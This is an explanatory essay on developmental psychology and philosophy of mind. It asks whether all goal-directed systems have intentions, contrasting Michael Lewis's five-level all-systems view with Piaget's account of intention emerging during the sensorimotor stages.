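# Do all goal-directed systems have intentions, or does intention emerge at a stage of development?

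## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour tends towards an end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. Animals, growing plants, immune cells and some machines all fit this description. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether all such systems have intentions, or whether intention appears only in some, at some stage of development. The developmental psychologist Michael Lewis (1990), in *The Development of Intentionality and the Role of Consciousness*, came to the question through an observation about infants. A two-month-old with a string fastened to her wrist learns that pulling it brings a picture of a smiling face and a burst of children's singing. When the experimenters switch this effect off, she pulls more often and her face looks angry.

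Did she mean to bring the picture and the music back? Lewis distinguishes three answers.

- On the mechanistic view, nobody needs the notion of intention to explain the pulling, or to explain anything an adult does, because the environment and the organism's biology cause all of it.
- On the mixed model, which Lewis finds in the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, a two-month-old does not yet mean to do anything, but she will have acquired intentions by some point in her first two years.
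- On the all-systems view, which is Lewis's own, she did mean to bring them back, because every goal-directed system has intentions and development only raises their level.

Lewis, who holds the all-systems view, says that a T-cell (a cell of the immune system) has an intention when it moves after a foreign protein, that a leaf has one when it moves towards the sun, that an eight-week-old intends to learn, and that adults intend to go to work. He acknowledges that the claim that intention exists at all is made "without any basis of proof"; people have the idea, but other cultures or times might do without it. He therefore treats the dispute as a choice between descriptions, to be judged by how well each one accounts for the facts of development. This makes it harder for any single experiment to settle the dispute, and much depends on what the words mean.

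Lewis's paper appeared in *Psychological Inquiry* as a target article, a long paper that the journal prints with responses from other researchers. The same issue included twelve commentaries and a reply by Lewis. Some commentators indicated their objections in their titles, including "Goal ≠ Intent", "A Matter of Definition", and "Is a Levels Model of Intention Just Another Mixed Model?" Mounoud (1990) remarked in *Consciousness as a Necessary Transitional Phenomenon in Cognitive Development* that Lewis's main target was Piaget, who had died ten years earlier. The commentary begins by disputing Lewis's reading of Piaget.

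### Goal-directedness

Philosophers of biology usually recognise goal-directed behaviour by two marks, persistence and plasticity, which go back to work by Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in the 1970s. Persistence means the system returns to its course after a disturbance. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives the example of a bacterium swimming towards food, which recovers from one deviation after another, whereas a thrown ball deflected by a gust of wind stays deflected. Machines can also show persistence. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) describes a homing torpedo that follows the noise of passing whales for a while and then returns to its path towards the ship.

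Plasticity means that the system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) takes this definition from Nagel. McShea and Babcock mention only the different starting points, and the difference between the definitions matters for simple devices.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees shows persistence, because when an open window cools the room, it turns on the heating until the temperature is back at 20. It also shows some plasticity, because it can bring the room to 20 from different starting temperatures, such as 12 or 17. But its plasticity is limited, since all it can do is switch the heating on or off. A plant on a windowsill bends towards the light, and if its owner turns the pot round, the new growth bends back the other way. The plant's path varies with the position of the light, but it always moves by growing.

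Lewis's example of an action that nobody hesitates to explain by an intention is a person going to the refrigerator for butter. If a chair is in the way, she walks round it. If the refrigerator is empty, she may look on the table or go to the shop. She can also say beforehand what she is about to do, and she can decide to eat dry bread instead. People often pursue goals more messily than this. McShea and Babcock describe a man who does not much want to clear the pinecones from his yard but sets out to do it, stops for a snack, breaks off for a more urgent chore, and eventually gets to the yard.

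The thermostat, the plant and the person all show both marks to some degree. The parties disagree about whether these marks are enough for intention, or whether intention also requires something that only the person has.

The two marks are too broad. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and it gets there from any point on the rim. Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, so he added a requirement, "orthogonality", meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure, and he thinks that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have arguably failed. Behaviour also often leaves open which of several outcomes is *the* goal, and sometimes there is no end state to reach, as when a salmon heads for a native stream that has dried up. The philosopher Tugby argues that even if the definition includes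 what the system *would* do under other disturbances, it is difficult to avoid counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

Barandiaran and Rama propose a stricter test in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy along the way, and finish in a meaningful way. It can finish by registering success and moving on, by persisting because the goal is still unmet, or by giving up coherently. The marble plainly fails this test. A thermostat probably does too, although it is debatable whether switching off at 20 degrees counts as registering success.

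These difficulties are most serious for the view that all goal-directed systems have intentions. If goal-directedness is sufficient for intention, every doubtful case that fits the definition must have an intention, and a definition that included marbles would give them intentions too. Lewis works from examples rather than defining goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, and he holds that goals contain desires. Mounoud noticed that some of Lewis's formulations extend to inanimate systems, and chose to read the thesis as limited to systems that have desires or emotions. That reading presumably excludes the thermostat, but one then has to explain why it includes the leaf.

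The term "goal-directed" is also ambiguous. Researchers who study animal cognition often reserve it for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal, meaning an inner state that stands for the outcome the animal is after. Okasha points out that an insect flying towards a light is goal-directed in the broad sense used by Nagel and others, but is a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed in this narrower sense. The examples of the leaf and the T-cell make it clear that Lewis intends the broad sense, which makes his thesis a bold claim. In the narrow sense it would be close to a truism, since a system that acts because it represents an outcome and wants it has most of what anyone means by an intention.

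### Intention and aboutness

An intention, in the everyday sense, is the purpose with which someone does something, or the state of being set on doing it. Philosophers also use the word "intentionality" for a different property, aboutness, which thoughts, sentences and pictures have when they are directed at something. *Untangling the Know of Intentionality* quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's explanation that some things are "of" or "about" others, or "represent" them. A belief that there is butter in the refrigerator has aboutness, and so does a map.

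In *Intension, Intention, and Early Precursors of Will*, a commentary on Lewis, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone (1990) distinguishes referential from conative intentionality. Referential intentionality is the directedness of a symbol toward the thing it stands for, as in "I do not see the intention of this painting!" Conative intentionality has to do with striving or will, as in "I have the intention to go to the art gallery." His main example of the referential kind is Picasso's *Guernica*, which represents the bombing of a town and the suffering of its people. Picasso no doubt had purposes in painting it, but the canvas represents the bombing without having any purposes of its own.

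So aboutness can occur without intention. Intention without aboutness is much harder to imagine, because someone who is set on fetching the butter is in a state that is about the butter. Arguments about infants can easily go wrong by inferring an intention from the fact that a mental state is about something. Suppose that a two-month-old remembers the picture and the music after they stop. Her memory is about them, but it does not follow that she is set on getting them back, any more than remembering a holiday means planning another one. Two of the commentators, Pascual-Leone and Michael Chapman, complain that Lewis fails to keep the two senses apart.

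### Intending beforehand and intending while acting

Even in its everyday sense, "intention" covers more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses: a person can intend to do something in the future, can do one thing with the intention of bringing about another, and can do something intentionally. Philosophers have found it hard to say what unites these. A person may intend to write a book review before taking any action toward it, even opening the book, and she may wave her arm intentionally without having planned to.

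John Searle, a philosopher on whom Lewis draws heavily, dealt with the arm-waving case by distinguishing a prior intention from an intention in action. A prior intention is an intention to do something later. It may never be carried out, because, as McDowell (2011) notes, someone may prevent the person from acting, or she may change her mind or forget. An intention in action belongs to the action while it is under way. A woman who decides at breakfast to buy butter after work has a prior intention. If she catches a falling butter dish on the spur of the moment, she catches it intentionally but without a prior intention. As Proust (2012) summarises Searle's theory in *Action*, actions without a prior intention are also intentional and share part of the structure of planned ones.

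Lewis uses this idea to count walking, talking and listening as intentional actions, even though they look too automatic to have been planned. It also lets him claim that a two-month-old intended the effect *in* pulling the string, whether or not she had decided beforehand to pull it. A lack of any sign of planning would not count against that claim. This may explain some of the disagreement about when intention begins, because researchers who look for infants setting out to obtain a result are looking for something closer to a plan.

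But Searle's distinction gives Lewis less support than he might want. For Searle, an intention in action is still a mental component of the action, and it has to represent the movement as well as cause it. Thermostats and leaves also act without a plan, but showing that intention does not require planning does not settle whether they have this mental component. Lewis himself reports that Searle would restrict such mental structures to humans.

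People apply the adverb "intentionally" more loosely than the noun "intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. We would say that he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he is not trying to kill them. For infants, the aim is what matters. A baby who pulls a string also tugs her sleeve and perhaps shakes her chair, so to credit her with an intention we have to identify which of these effects she was trying to produce.

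### Having intentions and understanding them

When children begin to have intentions is a separate question from when they begin to understand that other people have them. Much of the research on infants and young children addresses only the second question. If an experimenter shows infants a hand reaching for a toy and records how long they look when the hand goes somewhere else, the result is evidence about how infants interpret another person's action. Studies that ask older children whether a character broke a cup on purpose or by accident also test only their understanding of others' intentions.

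Lewis considers this approach but mostly decides against it. He argues that studies of whether children can tell accidental from intentional behaviour tend to reveal what the children understand by the words "accidental" and "intentional". Such studies also need children who speak or at least follow speech, and since the language already contains the distinction, the answers may reflect what adults have taught them. These objections apply much less to experiments that measure looking than to interviews. Lewis accepts that infants who cannot yet speak behave in ways that would lead an observer to credit them with some understanding of intention.

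Still, an early understanding of other people's intentions would be poor evidence that the two-month-old pulling her string has intentions of her own. A dog can be set on getting a ball without any idea of what its owner intends, and an observer might in principle recognise purposes in others while having few of its own. The string-pulling case is useful to Lewis partly because it avoids this problem, since the evidence is what the infant herself does when pulling the string stops working.

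## The mixed model: intention as a stage in Piaget's account of infancy

More than fifty years before Lewis's article, Piaget described a baby much like the string-puller. Lying in a cradle, the baby grabs a cord hanging from the top, which shakes all the rattles above him, and then he pulls it again. Piaget thought this baby was repeating an interesting result but had not yet set out to obtain one. His reasons for this distinction are the best argument for the mixed model.

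They come from Piaget's *The Origins of Intelligence in Children* (1936), which rests on observations of his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. He sometimes watched by the crib and sometimes set the child a small problem. Three children from one family can't establish the ages at which infants in general do things, and Piaget didn't claim much precision. In a footnote to a later book, *La psychologie de l'enfant*, he and Bärbel Inhelder warn that every age given is only an approximate average. His argument depends much more on the order of the stages than on the ages at which they occur.

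### The six stages

Piaget called the period before language "sensorimotor" because the infant deals with the world by perceiving and moving. He divided it into six stages. The ages below follow Baylor University's *Piaget's Sensorimotor and Preoperational Stages*. A "circular reaction" is an action that the infant repeats because of its result.

1. Reflexes (birth to 1 month). A newborn sucks, and gets better at it with practice. After a few days he finds the nipple more easily when it has slipped out of his mouth. He also sucks on nothing between meals.
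2. Primary circular reactions (1 to 4 months). The infant acquires his first habits, which centre on his own body. Thumb-sucking is the usual example. Such habits can be stubborn: according to Macmillan's *Sensorimotor Intelligence*, a four-month-old who has practised sucking his thumb may spit out a pacifier and go back to the thumb.
3. Secondary circular reactions (4 to 8 months). The result now lies outside the infant's body, as when he pulls the cord and the rattles shake.
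4. Coordination of means and end (8 to 12 months). A toy disappears under a cushion, and the infant moves the cushion to get it. A few months earlier he would have drawn back his hand or, if the object was his bottle, screamed. He already knew how to push things and how to grasp them. What is new is that he does one for the sake of the other.
5. Experiment, or tertiary circular reactions (12 to 18 months). The child looks for means that he didn't have before, by trying things out. He discovers, for instance, that he can bring a toy closer by pulling the rug on which it lies.
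6. Mental invention (18 to 24 months). One child wanted a thimble from a matchbox that was open only a crack. She fumbled with the box and failed. Then she stopped and studied it, slowly opening and closing her mouth as if to imitate the widening of the gap, and suddenly slipped her finger into the crack and opened the box.

The baby with the cord is at the third stage. Lewis's two-month-old is younger than Piaget would expect for a baby whose pulling has an effect outside her body. That might show that Piaget dated the third stage too late, but it would not by itself show that he misdescribed it, because pulling a string and enjoying the result is what he meant by a circular reaction.

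### Why the separation of means and end matters

Piaget treated the separation of means from ends as the mark of intention. A child shows this separation when she can use one action for several ends, or several actions for one end.

If someone intends a result, the result must in some way be fixed before she acts, and it must be describable apart from the action that produces it. Piaget thinks neither condition clearly holds for the baby who pulls the cord. Pulling and rattling make up a single event that the baby enjoys and repeats, so saying that he pulls *in order to* shake the rattles adds little to saying that he repeats the whole sequence. But when a child pushes a cushion away and takes the toy, she can't be repeating a pleasant sequence, because pushing cushions is not what pleases her. If the cushion won't move, she may try something else, because the toy is her goal throughout and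 pushing is a means to it.

Piaget had evidence that the younger baby doesn't separate means from ends. After learning to shake the rattles by pulling a cord, the baby also pulls it to act on objects two yards away, or on sounds. He seems to credit the result to the whole act of pulling, regardless of what the cord is tied to. But if someone hangs a new toy from the top of the cradle, the baby looks for the cord, so he is already using an old means for a new end. Piaget took this as the beginning of a separation and put the child on the threshold of intelligence. The third stage therefore makes it hard to give a precise date for when intention begins.

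The same criterion explains why Piaget counts conditioned sucking as habit. Suppose that a baby a few weeks old has learned to start sucking as soon as her mother lays her in the feeding position, before anything touches her lips. She has learned something, and it serves a need. Piaget even denied that association alone could keep such a response going: Pavlov's dog salivates at the bell only as long as the bell means food, and stops when the food no longer comes. So the result matters to the baby. But the position, the sucking and the milk form a fixed series, and the milk comes only as its last step. She has no other way of pursuing the milk, and she can't use the sucking to get anything else. Piaget accordingly discusses acquired sucking habits under the heading of "elementary" adaptations. (Whether very young infants are in fact so limited is a question for experiments.)

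The child with the rug shows what Piaget thought was missing. She sees a toy on the rug, out of reach, and stretches for it without success. She then takes hold of a corner of the rug, either by chance or because it is the nearest thing she can reach. She notices that the toy moves a little when the rug does, and she gradually learns to pull the rug until she can grasp the toy. She wanted the toy before she had any way of getting it, and she kept wanting it while one method failed and another took its place. Once she has the toy, she loses interest in the rug.

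A younger child may also pull the rug, after training or a lucky accident, and the two behaviors can look the same. Piaget told them apart by putting the toy beside the rug. The younger child still pulls, but the child at the fifth stage doesn't, because she understands that the toy has to be *on* the rug. We can therefore infer very little from one successful pull, and need to see what the child does when the situation changes.

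But this test measures more than intention. A child who pulls the rug while the toy lies next to it may want the toy very much and be mistaken about what pulling the rug will do. Similarly, an adult who keeps pressing the button of a broken lift still intends to call the lift. The younger child clearly doesn't understand how the means works, but her useless pulling is consistent with either having or lacking an end. The cushion is better evidence on this point, since there the infant already does one thing to make another possible. This is a reason to look for the start of intention at the fourth stage.

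### A difference of degree and a reversal

Mounoud shows that Piaget's position had two sides. Piaget held that infants start without intention and develop it later, which seems to oppose Lewis's view, but on the other side of his position he nearly agreed with Lewis.

Piaget distinguished the functions of behaviour from the structures that carry them out. By a function he meant something very general. He described an organism as a cycle in which its own elements, *a*, *b* and *c*, combine with elements of the environment, *x*, *y* and *z*:

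*a* + *x* → *b*
*b* + *y* → *c*
*c* + *z* → *a*

Suppose the environment changes, so that *x* becomes *x′*. Either the cycle breaks or the organism changes too. If the organism changes, *a* + *x′* gives *b′*, but *b′* + *y* still gives *c*, and the cycle closes again. Piaget called the taking in of outside elements assimilation, and the change from *b* to *b′* accommodation. Adaptation is a balance between the two. Each step can be a chemical reaction, as in digestion, or a movement of the body. The scheme applies equally to a newborn at the breast and an adult solving a problem.

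In Piaget's account, intention has no sharp beginning. He wrote, in a passage Mounoud quotes, that elementary and intentional adaptations differ only in degree. He thought an intended action is just a more complex whole, and the division between the two is artificial. He even saw a first "duality of desire and satisfaction" in the newborn who searches for the nipple.

Structures, however, do change. Piaget compares the mind with the body. The main functions of life are the same in all organisms, but the organs that perform them differ greatly from one group to another. A fish and a dog both take in oxygen, but the fish uses gills and the dog uses lungs. Similarly, a newborn and a two-year-old may both seek what they need, while very different processes control the seeking. Piaget thought that psychologists who overlook this distinction between function and structure tend to err either by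 reading the features of higher stages into lower ones or by breaking development up into stages with nothing in common. He would presumably have seen Lewis's T-cell example as the first kind of error.

According to Piaget, the structural change is in the order of events. Mounoud (1990) describes both orders in *Consciousness and intentionality in cognitive development*. At the beginning of life, a need throws the infant out of balance, the infant acts, and some awareness follows from the action. Later, the child is first aware of a problem or a goal, then connects it with a means, and then acts. Piaget described this as a reversal, in which awareness of where the action is going now directs it, whereas earlier the infant was at most aware of how it had turned out.

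Piaget called the link between means and goal in the second chain "implication" in a broad sense, by which he meant a connection between meanings rather than one event causing another. Hunger causes a newborn to search for the nipple, whereas the child on the floor pulls the rug because it has come to *mean* a way to the toy.

Piaget tried to reconcile these two sides by distinguishing the observer's point of view from the infant's. Someone watching a newborn search for the breast can rightly describe the search as having an aim. But the aim doesn't yet exist for the newborn, who isn't aware of it as separate from the searching. An observer can therefore describe the behaviour as continuous even though there is a break in how the child experiences it. This account is coherent, and it gives Piaget a reply to anyone who points out how similar early and late behaviour look. It also makes the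 break harder to check, since we can observe only the behaviour. Mounoud doesn't accept the related contrast that Piaget later drew between biological structures, which are built into a way of functioning, and mental structures, which result from it.

### The part that consciousness plays

Lewis separates intention from consciousness. As Mounoud reads Piaget, however, intention requires consciousness, and consciousness arises from "disadaptation", a failure of the action to fit the situation. An infant who is nursing without trouble has no need to be aware of the milk as a goal. When a child reaches for a toy and misses, she becomes aware of it as something she wants and doesn't have. The failure separates the goal from the means, which had been parts of a single act, so she can now keep the goal in mind while she looks for a means.

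In a 1933 study, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède treated consciousness as a control apparatus that makes plans and supervises their execution. Mounoud says that Piaget followed him in giving consciousness a major role. Piaget thought that newborns have a primary consciousness that something is desirable or painful, but lack awareness of a goal as distinct from the act that reaches it.

Misfit can't fully explain awareness, though. A thermostat also responds to a misfit, and hardly anyone supposes that it becomes aware of a problem. Piaget describes when awareness appears in a creature already capable of it, but he says much less about why a failed reach should make a child aware when a cold room doesn't make a thermostat aware. Lewis raises a similar point in his main objection to the mixed model, which is that it has to explain where intention comes from.

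On Piaget's account, infants have intentions before they have representations. He thought that representations appear only at the sixth stage, partly out of imitation that the child no longer acts out. The infant who moves the cushion at nine or ten months therefore has no representation of the toy, and the meanings that guide her are part of the actions themselves. Mounoud finds this the most striking feature of Piaget's position. Many readers would say that the infant must represent a toy she can't see. If they are right, Piaget has put either intention too early or representation too late.

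### Disagreement over the date

Mounoud places the emergence of intention at Piaget's fourth stage, at 8 to 12 months, when the child coordinates means and ends. He adds that Piaget repeatedly admitted this choice was partly arbitrary. Lewis places intention later. He grants that on Piaget's account children set out to obtain a result by the end of the first year, but he calls this a limited form of intention, because the child only applies a means she already has to a new end. He reads Piaget as assuming intention proper only at the end of the fifth stage, which Lewis puts at about 15 months, when the child can form goals and plans without an outside prompt and combine many means with many ends.

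The organisation of Piaget's book suggests a third date for the emergence of intention. The first part, on "elementary" adaptations, covers the first two stages. The second part, on "intentional" adaptations, begins with the third stage, in which the baby repeats interesting effects.

These readings give the same account of what infants do, and roughly when. They differ on whether intention requires a first hint of separation between means and end, a clear case with familiar means, or a free choice among means. Mounoud's date fits the stated criterion best, since Piaget wrote that the distinction of means and ends "sets intention free". On Lewis's date, intention requires something closer to planning, and so begins near the stage at which Piaget introduced representation.

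Piaget thought it made little sense to ask exactly when intelligence begins, because the answer depends on the criterion one picks, and *La psychologie de l'enfant* lists several, including directed groping, sudden insight and the coordination of means and ends. The real problem, for him, was how each stage grows out of the one before. Because the boundary is vague, the mixed model needn't claim that an infant's first intention appears at a precise moment, but the distinction between intended and unintended acts can still be real. Michael Chapman, in his commentary on Lewis, proposed reading the six stages in this way, as a series that runs from a typical unintended act, the reflex, to a typical intended one, with unclear cases between.

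Piaget's later work gives a more serious reason to doubt the boundary. In two books of 1974, he gave much the same account of a later stage of development. Mounoud points out that sensorimotor intelligence, which had marked the start of conscious, mental life in the 1936 account, was now the automatic, biological level, as reflexes had been before, and consciousness began with concepts. If the same transition from automatic to conscious can happen more than once, it may not mark the point at which intention first appears.

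### Later accounts that tie intention to a stage

In Mounoud's theory, intention belongs to a phase that returns with each new kind of skill. He thinks that development alternates between periods of adaptation, in which behaviour is smooth and automatic, and periods of reorganisation, in which the infant becomes aware of what she is doing and her behaviour becomes intentional. His main example is reaching. Newborns already make organised movements towards things, but between about 6 and 20 weeks their reaching becomes awkward, as though the situation no longer made sense to them. They don't grasp what they see with any success until after 6 months, and they don't shape and turn the hand in advance to suit the object until after a year. Once they have mastered this, the skill becomes automatic again, and they lose the awareness that helped them build it. Mounoud also holds that no stage, including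 birth, begins without representations, so his theory is less open than Piaget's to the objection that something comes from nothing. Oddly, though, it isn't clear that he could count a practised adult's steps to the refrigerator as intentional in the way that Lewis does, because she takes them automatically.

Other psychologists stayed closer to Piaget's criterion. Writing in 1991, Douglas Frye also traced the origins of intention to the last months of the first year, when infants begin to carry out one action for the sake of another.

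Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, distinguish intentions from goals. They start from the thermostat, which has a set temperature, a way of changing the room's temperature and a way of sensing it, and find the same loop in human action. They define a goal as an inner state that guides behaviour towards a result, such as an open box. An intention is a plan that the organism chooses and commits to in pursuit of the goal, so it includes both the end and the means. Cutting up a box may be opening it or making kindling, depending on the goal. By this definition, a system could pursue a goal without having an intention if it had no plans to choose between.

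Their example of a child with new scissors shows how one might find out what a child wants. She may want the box open and be using the scissors as a means, or she may want to cut it open herself. If someone else opens the box before she does, she will be pleased in the first case and upset in the second.

Tomasello and colleagues ask how infants come to understand the actions of others, not whether organisms produce intentional actions, "which many do", so the ages in this paper are not the ages at which infants first have intentions. In their account, infants first see that people move by themselves, then that people pursue goals and persist when they fail, and finally that people choose among plans. Infants begin to understand intentions around their first birthday, they say, close to the age at which Piaget's children began to search for new means.

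Tomasello returned to agents' own actions in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), this time describing stages in the evolution of species. He distinguishes goal-directed agents, represented by a lizard-like early vertebrate, from intentional agents, which he thinks arrived with the early mammals. Both pursue goals flexibly, but intentional agents can also consider possible actions and choose between them before acting. This is a mixed model of evolution, and it contradicts Lewis because the lizard has goals but, in Tomasello's sense of the word, no intentions.

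## The all-systems view: Lewis's five levels of intention

Lewis would credit Tomasello's lizard with intentions simply because it has goals. He holds that all goal-directed systems are intentional but differ in what their goals consist of. Every goal contains an emotional state. Some also contain knowledge, such as how to reach the end, and a few contain the system's awareness that the goal is its own. He describes goals as "ideas with emotion". On this view, a newborn has simple intentions from her first day, though she has yet to develop most of what adults mean by the word.

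### Desire as the link between thought and action

Lewis thinks a theory of intention has to explain how knowledge leads to action, and his explanation is desire. A person may know that there is butter in the refrigerator and stay in her chair. If she also wants the butter, thinking of it makes her get up. Lewis uses "desire" very broadly, to cover what other psychologists call motives, drives and innate releasing mechanisms (built-in triggers for a behaviour), and he makes little distinction between desire and emotion.

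Lewis takes from Darwin the idea that emotions include patterns of action. When an animal sees a predator and feels fear, fleeing is part of the fear. So a goal that contains an emotion already includes a tendency towards some kind of action, and the theory needs no further step to explain how the goal leads to movement.

Psychologists had long argued about whether thought produces emotion or the reverse. Lewis finds examples of both. When someone hears that her cousin has won the lottery, the news causes an emotion, which then affects what she thinks about next. A student works for an examination because she expects to feel good when she passes. Lewis concludes that thought and emotion depend on each other and that it is a mistake to study them as if they were unrelated. He therefore describes development as a change in both the emotion and the idea that make up a goal.

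Lewis also uses desire as an alternative to Piaget's test for intention, which is whether someone uses several means to one end or one means to several ends. He doubts that any such pattern of behaviour is decisive. A man may put on his left shoe first every morning because he prefers to, and doing it the same way each time doesn't make it unintended. An engineer could also build a machine that tries one action after another until something works, and we couldn't infer an intention from its flexibility. The second example is awkward for Lewis because the machine seems to be goal-directed, so by his own thesis it has intentions, unless it has no goals in his sense because it has no desires.

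Lewis suggests that desire and intention may be synonymous. In everyday speech they differ, since a man on a diet can want a dessert without intending to eat it. Lewis can describe this man at the higher levels of his scheme, where people choose among their desires, but at the lowest level wanting and intending are the same thing. This makes the claim that newborns have intentions easier to accept, but also less surprising. Piaget also saw desire in newborns, so Mounoud thinks Lewis's account of the lowest level only partly contradicts Piaget.

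### The same behaviour at different ages

If newborns have intentions, we need to know how their behaviour relates to similar-looking behaviour in older children. Lewis works this out for imitation. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that very young infants stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it. A two-year-old who copies the way another child plays with a toy is also imitating, and most people would say she means to.

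Lewis proposes calling both the newborn's and the two-year-old's behaviour imitation, but placing them at different levels, which different processes may control. If the newborn were doing just what the two-year-old does, imitation wouldn't develop at all. Some researchers kept the word "imitation" for older infants and called the newborn's behaviour "matching", but Lewis thinks this comes close to a stage theory, because imitation proper then has no earlier form. A rat may imitate too, at a different level from a one-year-old child. He warns that two species can reach the same level of an ability by different means, so we shouldn't infer a shared history from similar behaviour.

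With this proposal, Lewis can credit the newborn with an ability without crediting her with a two-year-old's understanding. The proposal works best when there is an independent way to tell that the early and late forms of an ability belong together. Imitation meets this condition because an observer can see whether the infant's movement matches the adult's. Mounoud points out that intention, unlike imitation, isn't a category of behaviour, and that Lewis gives no behavioural criteria for recognising it.

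It has also become doubtful whether newborns imitate. In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. They found a fairly large average effect, 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied widely between studies. None of thirteen differences in method explained this variation, but differences between research groups partly did. In the largest study that followed infants over time, 106 infants failed to imitate any of nine gestures at any of four ages between one and nine weeks. Davis and colleagues suggest that newborns may imitate only under conditions that some laboratories have created, or that they may not imitate at all and the average may reflect researchers' freedom in collecting and analysing data. However, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, reported that 42 newborns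 no more than three days old copied gestures, and that an early phase of response gave way to one they call voluntary.

If newborns turn out not to imitate, Lewis loses an example but can keep his method. Smiling would work just as well, since nobody disputes that newborns smile in their sleep and older infants smile at faces.

Lewis's own later work poses a more serious difficulty. Writing again about newborns and two-year-olds in *Studying Emotional Development*, Lewis (2014) says that early action patterns don't result from mental states, although the same patterns can later. A four-month-old looks sad when someone stops playing with her, while a two-year-old can look sad before a game has begun, at the thought that it will end. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that newborns act intentionally, because in 1990 he described intention as a property of the mind, along with believing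 and hoping.

### Three processes behind the levels

In the 1990 scheme, Lewis distinguishes three ways a system can relate to its goals. In adaptive intention, emotion alone drives the system towards what it needs to survive. In knowledge intention, the system also acts on what it knows, including what its goals are. In conscious intention, it is aware of itself as having those goals.

Lewis takes the idea of knowledge intention partly from the computer scientist Allen Newell, who thought of every system as having a body of knowledge that it uses to reach its goals. Lewis calls this kind of knowledge "subjective self-awareness", a slightly misleading name, since a person at this level knows what she wants without paying attention to herself. He thinks most adult thinking is like this. In "objective self-awareness", a person observes her own thoughts and aims.

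An example from Lewis's later book shows the difference. A driver's front tyre bursts at 60 miles an hour. For the next 45 seconds he attends to the steering wheel, the feel of the tyre and the cars going past. He notices that he is shaking, and experiences fear, only once he has stopped at the side of the road. Under the 1990 scheme, he intended to reach the roadside all along and became aware of his own state afterwards.

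Newell would probably have treated awareness of one's goals as one more layer of knowledge. Lewis thinks it is different in kind, as a memory of having remembered something is different from an ordinary memory, and that it may depend on different parts of the brain. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist Julian Jaynes: we can't derive the wetness of water from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen, and consciousness likewise emerged in a way that we can't derive from its parts. (Here Lewis accepts for consciousness the kind of emergence that he finds so hard to accept for intention.)

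### The five levels

The three processes produce five levels. As Mounoud reads the scheme, adaptive intention covers Levels I and II, knowledge intention covers Levels III and IV, and conscious intention is Level V.

| Level | What activates the goal | Desires | Representations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Necessity | Survival functions built into the organism | Only approach and avoidance | None, apart from the desires themselves | A newborn sucks on an object in her mouth, or blinks when something looms up |
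| II. Interactive necessity | An event in the surroundings | The first distinct emotions | Associations between events and goals begin to form | An infant smiles at a face |
| III. Action intent | An anticipated desire, without any outside event | More distinct emotions | Simple representations of goals and of the situations that go with them | An infant acts in order to produce the face |
| IV. Divergent intent | A choice among represented goals | All the primary emotions, and a desire for control | Complex representations that the organism can combine | A cat finds a new way to its owner's lap |
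| V. Conscious intent | Thought about one's own wishes, as well as everything above | Self-conscious emotions such as pride and shame | Representations of one's own representations | A person realises that she doesn't really want what she intended to do |

**Level I.** Lewis puts sucking, blinking, breathing and the beating of the heart at this level. He knows that calling such things intentional offends common sense, but he gives three reasons for doing so. He assumes that all goal-directed systems have intentions, he has no difficulty ascribing intention to an adaptive system with emotions, and he argues that the mixed model gets into trouble if it denies intention here and asserts it later. The first two reasons mostly restate his thesis, so the case for Level I depends largely on whether the mixed model really is in trouble.

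His formula for goals also fits Level I rather poorly, because if there is no representation apart from desire, a goal at that level is mostly emotion and contains almost no idea.

**Level II.** According to Lewis, an infant smiles for internal reasons until about three months. She often smiles during sleep, and when awake she may or may not smile at a face. Later she smiles when she sees something like a face, and not otherwise. The desire to smile is still hers, but an event must now activate it. Because her actions now depend on events, she can be conditioned and learn. Adults act at this level too, as when one person yawns because another has yawned.

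The line between the first two levels isn't sharp. A newborn blinks when something looms, so an outside event seems to matter even at Level I. Lewis concedes that one could call all adaptive functions interactive, but he keeps the distinction because he thinks cases like the smile differ enough to warrant it.

Parents often say that a baby smiles at a visitor because she likes him. Lewis thinks they are attributing a more adult kind of intention to her than she has, but that doing so may affect how her intentions develop.

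**Level III.** At Level III the infant can start with the desire to smile and act to produce a face, whereas at Level II the face prompted the desire. Lewis explains this reversal by memory. Faces have made her want to smile many times and in many places, so she comes to associate the desire with the face, and the association works in either direction. Once she can hold this association in mind, she can anticipate the pleasure before any face appears, and the anticipated pleasure can prompt her to act. Lewis compares the result to superstition because the infant doesn't yet separate what she wants from the action supposed to bring it about.

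Lewis calls Level III the most problematic of the five and isn't sure it is a separate level. It might be only an elaboration of Level II, and he separates them mainly because infants' memory has grown. This doubt is significant because he also says that intention takes on its more mature function at Level III.

**Level IV.** The organism can now choose between goals by comparing how desirable they are, and between actions by comparing how likely they are to work. It can also solve a problem in thought before it moves. Lewis's cat usually jumps from the floor straight onto his lap. One day books are in the way, so the cat jumps onto the desk and walks carefully from there to his lap. Observers readily speak of intention at about this level, because the behaviour passes the usual test of multiple means and multiple ends.

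Lewis adds that the experience of controlling events produces a desire for control itself. This desire acts as a "master emotion", because an organism that wants control will look for new ways to reach its goals. This is one of the few places where he explains how reaching one level helps bring about the next.

**Level V.** As far as anyone knows, the cat can't reflect on its wish to reach the lap. A person can recognize that she intended to do something but doesn't wish to do it, so she can revise her intentions as well as her means. According to Lewis, she can also sustain an intention by thinking about herself, without emotion driving it directly, because being aware that she wants something creates an emotion. To the extent that she is unaware of a wish, emotion controls what she does about it. Self-awareness also brings new goals, such as working hard at a task to feel proud or not trying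 it to avoid feeling ashamed.

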